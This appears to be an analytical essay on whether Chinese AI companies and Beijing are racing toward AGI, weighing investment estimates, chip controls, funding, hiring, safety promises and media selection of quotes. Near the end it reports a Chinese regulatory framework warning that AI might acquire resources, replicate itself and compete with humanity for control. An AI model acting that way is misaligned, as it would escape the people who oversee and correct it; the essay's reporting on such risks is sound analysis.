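The estimated gap between Chinese and US AI investment depends on what the estimate includes. Goldman Sachs counts the capital spending of the largest companies, while Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* covers AI infrastructure. A team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, adds the cost of training and running models, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026).

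| Estimate for 2026 | China | United States | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs: four Chinese and five American companies | $100 billion | Over $750 billion | Up to 13% |
| Rhodium Group: AI infrastructure | $139 billion | About $800 billion | 15–20% |
| China Finance 40 Forum team: all AI-related spending | $220 billion | $840 billion | About 26% |

Rhodium's Chinese figure may leave out ByteDance. ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) describes it as the spending of 13 listed companies, and ByteDance isn't listed. Adding the full $70 billion would raise China's share to about 26%, matching the think tank's estimate.

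### Chips, money or conviction?

Chinese companies spend less partly because they earn less. The investment bank Jefferies calculated that in the second quarter of 2026, capital spending was 25% of sales at the big Chinese cloud companies and 33% at their American counterparts. If the Chinese companies had also spent 33%, Goldman's $100 billion figure for them would rise to $132 billion, which is still less than a fifth of the American figure. Their lower willingness to spend therefore explains only a small part of the gap. It probably explained more before that quarter, because Chinese spending jumped during it. Over the past four quarters, Chinese spending grew by 30% and American spending by 76%.

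The gap in computing power is wider than the gap in spending, because chip controls reduce how much computing power each yuan buys. Goldman estimates that the same computing power requires two to four times as much capital with Chinese chips as with imported ones, according to UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026) ("Mainland data-centre capacity is second in the world"). If half of Rhodium's $139 billion were spent on Chinese hardware at three times the cost, the total would buy only as much computing power as $93 billion spent on imported chips.

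New American rules in November 2026 gave some evidence of how much the controls matter to Chinese companies, which had been renting American chips abroad. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and large data centres need one to offer Chinese customers substantial computing power (Ganglani 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated that chips rented abroad could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027 (CNA, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

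Within three days, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company's next model would take longer to train. Wu said Alibaba might reduce its spending and lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* ("Eddie Wu: target of over 20 GW of global data centres may be lowered"). Losing access to chips changed both companies' plans, so a lack of conviction can't have been the only thing holding them back. But Wu had another reason to welcome a lower target. Alibaba's shares had fallen about 40% that year, partly because investors disliked the spending, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*.

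Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects money to be "probably more decisive" than chips in the long run. Chinese AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, less than 8% of what Rhodium expects China to spend on infrastructure. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes Liang Wenfeng as saying of DeepSeek, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." The platforms are under less financial pressure. ByteDance asked banks for $20 billion and received commitments of over $30 billion. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent more cash than they brought in during the first half of 2026, but so did Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter, by a combined $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* ("Tech giants lose $900 billion in value over AI").

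An investor who firmly expected AGI would fund a lab with very little revenue, so investment is hard to separate from conviction. Chinese investors have become much more willing to fund such labs. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國* ("China's AI infrastructure spending doubles but still trails America's").

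Chips therefore seem to be the main limit on what the leading labs can train, while income seems to be the main limit on what the platforms can spend. Each probably explains more of the gap than the companies' doubts about AGI do.

### Clusters, research, staff and safety

Training a very large model requires many chips working closely together, so a lab in a hurry to train one would want them in one place. ByteDance is in early talks about 5 to 6 gigawatts of new data centres in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, and DeepSeek is reportedly developing about 1 gigawatt there (Ekonomim's *TikTok'un sahibi ByteDance'tan Çin'de dev yatırım*, "Giant investment in China from TikTok's owner ByteDance"). A gigawatt is more than thirty times the power DeepSeek's chips would have needed in May, when it had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, which would use roughly 30 megawatts including cooling.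 Goldman thinks Chinese chips do 10–30% as much computing per unit of power as imported ones, so a site filled with them might give DeepSeek 3 to 10 times its present computing power. That is still a very large bet for a company with a few hundred staff. ByteDance's plan is harder to interpret, because it also needs data centres to run the Doubao chatbot.

Liang says DeepSeek also puts research before revenue. The evidence on Alibaba is mixed. The division that develops its models and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, but some of that loss came from running the Qwen app for consumers. In the company's results, Alibaba's finance chief promised "disciplined investments" with a focus on return on capital (Alibaba, 2026). Wu has said spending on AI computing should pay for itself within three years.

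Tencent expects its cash spending on equipment to stay near its peak through 2027 and then fall, according to Yicai's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026) ("Tencent: capital spending will still be at its peak in 2027"). Lau thinks equipment will be cheaper by 2028 and that the same data centres will do more work. A company that thought AGI was close and that more compute would speed its arrival would have little reason to plan a cut for 2028. ByteDance looks more committed, since its net profit margin fell from 26% in 2023 to about 16.7% in the first half of 2026, mainly because of AI spending, according to ifeng's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) ("ByteDance's first-half profit falls on AI investment").

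Hiring is a useful test because chip controls can't explain low pay. ByteDance grants its AI researchers virtual shares, whose price it raised by 30% between April and August 2026, according to The Standard's *ByteDance hikes Doubao virtual share price nearly 15pc to boost AI talent*. But Qian puts salaries at Chinese labs at roughly an eighth of those at American ones. A start-up may be unable to pay more, but a platform that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres could if it thought a few more top researchers would get it to AGI first.

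Zhipu has made the largest promise on safety. Tang Jie told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend two years on "Touch High", a project on AI that can improve itself, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint (2026). He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. It isn't clear where that money would come from, since Zhipu has earmarked about 60% of its $5 billion fundraising for new models and self-training.

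Other labs may be relying on American safety research. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says these labs see themselves as fast followers who can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. A lab with that attitude could expect AGI soon and still do little about its dangers, so neglect of safety is weak evidence that a lab doesn't believe in AGI.

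### Is China racing to AGI?

In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "believer" and a "skeptic" over whether China was "AGI-pilled". The term means convinced that AI will probably surpass people at essentially all cognitive work within years rather than decades, and that this justifies huge investment.

The believer cited the founders' declared goals and Liang's meetings with Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, had written in *People's Daily* that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong". Bank of China had also promised the AI industry 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years.

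The skeptic replied that the bank's money would also support robots, new materials and biomanufacturing. The money came to $28 billion a year, compared with planned spending of $100 billion a year on Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Li and Xi meet many companies, and after Liang's meeting with Li, the government's annual report emphasised applications of AI. The skeptic added that regulators had made companies wait months for permission to release chatbots, which a government in a race would be unlikely to do.

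They disagreed about whether a shortage of chips was holding Chinese companies back. The believer thought these companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if they could get the chips. The skeptic thought the bottleneck was a lack of belief in AGI, and said China had added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but had scattered them across small and often underused sites.

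ChinaTalk judged the skeptic's case stronger, especially on the government, but added that "China" isn't a single actor with a single aim. In February 2026, Chan likewise separated the government from the company leaders, who he noted often talk openly about pursuing AGI. He offered three tests of whether Beijing was racing:

- **Chip imports.** A government in a hurry would have let in as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible. Beijing instead tried to balance imports against support for Chinese chipmakers.
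- **Compute.** It would have pooled the country's chips. Beijing's national computing network is a long-term project to connect scattered data centres, and Chan saw no sign of the state taking over those of Alibaba or Tencent.
- **Open release.** It would have kept the best models secret. Beijing encourages companies to publish theirs.

These are good tests of belief in a short race to AGI, but weaker tests of belief in a long one. A government that expected AGI in 2040 might well protect its own chipmakers in 2026 to avoid depending on Nvidia later. Releasing models openly also suits a country that is behind, because it has fewer secrets to lose and can win users abroad.

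The chip test has since become harder to apply. In May, ByteDance was shifting more of its budget to Chinese chips, partly to heed Beijing's call (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*), which supports Chan. But by November, Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China, so Beijing could no longer reveal its priorities by admitting or refusing the chip. Goldman reports that policymakers plan to invest 2 trillion yuan over 2026–2030, a large sum, but it would fund computing networks rather than a single AGI project. Chinese labs were still releasing strong open models in September.

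The government's tone has become more competitive. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint. When Anthropic released its Mythos model, which can find security flaws automatically, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it. This is a race towards a particular capability that had alarmed the government, and officials could pursue it without expecting AGI.

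Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another of Thompson's interviewees, says AI is now the technology that China's leaders care about most, but that they value it for what it can do in other industries. He says Americans ask whether each advance means AGI is close, while China's leaders don't start from the conclusion that it is. His view is consistent with the clarification of the Politburo's wording in 2023.

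The skeptic's case against the companies has held up less well. These companies are planning clusters of far more than 100,000 chips, and investors are funding start-ups on a scale that would have seemed very unlikely in early 2025. Chorzempa thinks Chinese firms believe in AGI and self-improvement more than most observers realise, though he calls himself an outlier. The evidence is consistent with several companies trying to reach AGI, encouraged by a government that mainly wants its industries to use AI and the country to rely on Chinese chips.

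### Who gains from talking about AGI?

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their leaders now address shareholders whenever they speak in public. In a podcast quoted by Chan, Zhang Peng said Zhipu was founded to explore what AGI ultimately is, not simply to make money. He may well mean it, but the claim is also convenient for the head of an unprofitable company. Talk of AGI also helps companies hire staff and sell cloud computing. DeepSeek invites recruits to join it "on the eve of AGI", and Alibaba hopes to earn $100 billion from outside cloud customers in 2030.

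The wish for official approval often has the opposite effect. Beijing wants to hear about useful applications and Chinese chips, which encourages executives to say less about superintelligence than they believe. Wu told analysts in November that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's design unit, could already fully support the training of "ultra-large-scale" models. That was welcome news to both Beijing and future shareholders of T-Head, which had filed for a listing that month. He also said it was too early to know how the American rules would affect Qwen, a statement that deserves more weight because he gained nothing from it.

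Western labs have similar motives. In September, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, Dario Amodei called for the United States to maintain its chip controls and other measures to slow China. The controls hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. That doesn't make his warnings about China insincere, but a reader who discounts Wu's forecasts because Alibaba sells computing should also discount Amodei's, since Anthropic has a commercial interest too.

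### Which quotations reach English readers?

Translators and reporters can use only a small part of what Chinese executives say, and they choose the most striking part. Suppose 100 executives give speeches and five mention AGI. If a newsletter translates ten of the speeches, including those five, half of the executives its readers encounter will be talking about AGI. Readers will greatly overestimate how common such talk is, even if every translation is accurate.

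Reports of Tencent's earnings call in November give different impressions of the company because they selected different details. Fortune and CNA both quoted Lau's remark that the American rule "sets everyone back in China", and CNA put it in a subheading. Yicai's Chinese report led with capital spending and also covered the revenue of Tencent's office agent and the 30 million daily users of its new WeChat assistant. Somebody who read only CNA might think that Tencent was mainly worried about chips and miss that it was also launching products that don't need AGI.

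Headings can also mislead. One in Thompson's article describes China as seeing AI as one of many important bets, but directly below it Sheehan calls AI "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most. Qian complains more generally that Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and a few examples for the whole country. Striking doubts, such as Lin Junyang's 20% figure, are repeated as readily as striking ambitions, so selective quotation can make Chinese labs look either more confident or more pessimistic than they are.

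### Do they believe in AGI but not in superintelligence?

The best support for the claim that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence comes from the engineers in Mint's article. Some at China's top labs consider an existential threat from AI distant because the technology is immature and their own models trail American ones by months or more. Qian told the newspaper that people at American labs may see more dangerous things, and that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of assessing AI's effects on society.

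But these engineers were talking about danger, and how much people worry about superintelligence doesn't establish when they expect it. Someone could expect it in 2035 and think it will be easy to control. A few anonymous engineers also can't represent the staff of every Chinese lab, and their employers may see things differently.

Alibaba is the clearest counterexample to the stereotype. Wu has named superintelligence as the company's goal at two annual conferences, and in 2025 he gave it as the reason for building so many data centres. He fits one part of the stereotype, since he talks much more about super scientists and cheap thinking than about losing control of AI. Tang is another counterexample, because Zhipu is trying to build self-improving AI and says it will fund work to make it safe.

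Chinese regulators have described the danger more vividly than Wu has. In the 2025 edition of their AI safety framework, they warn of sudden leaps in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. The government therefore takes the risk of superintelligence seriously, though it shows little sign of pursuing the technology itself. Alibaba, which is pursuing it, says little about the risk.
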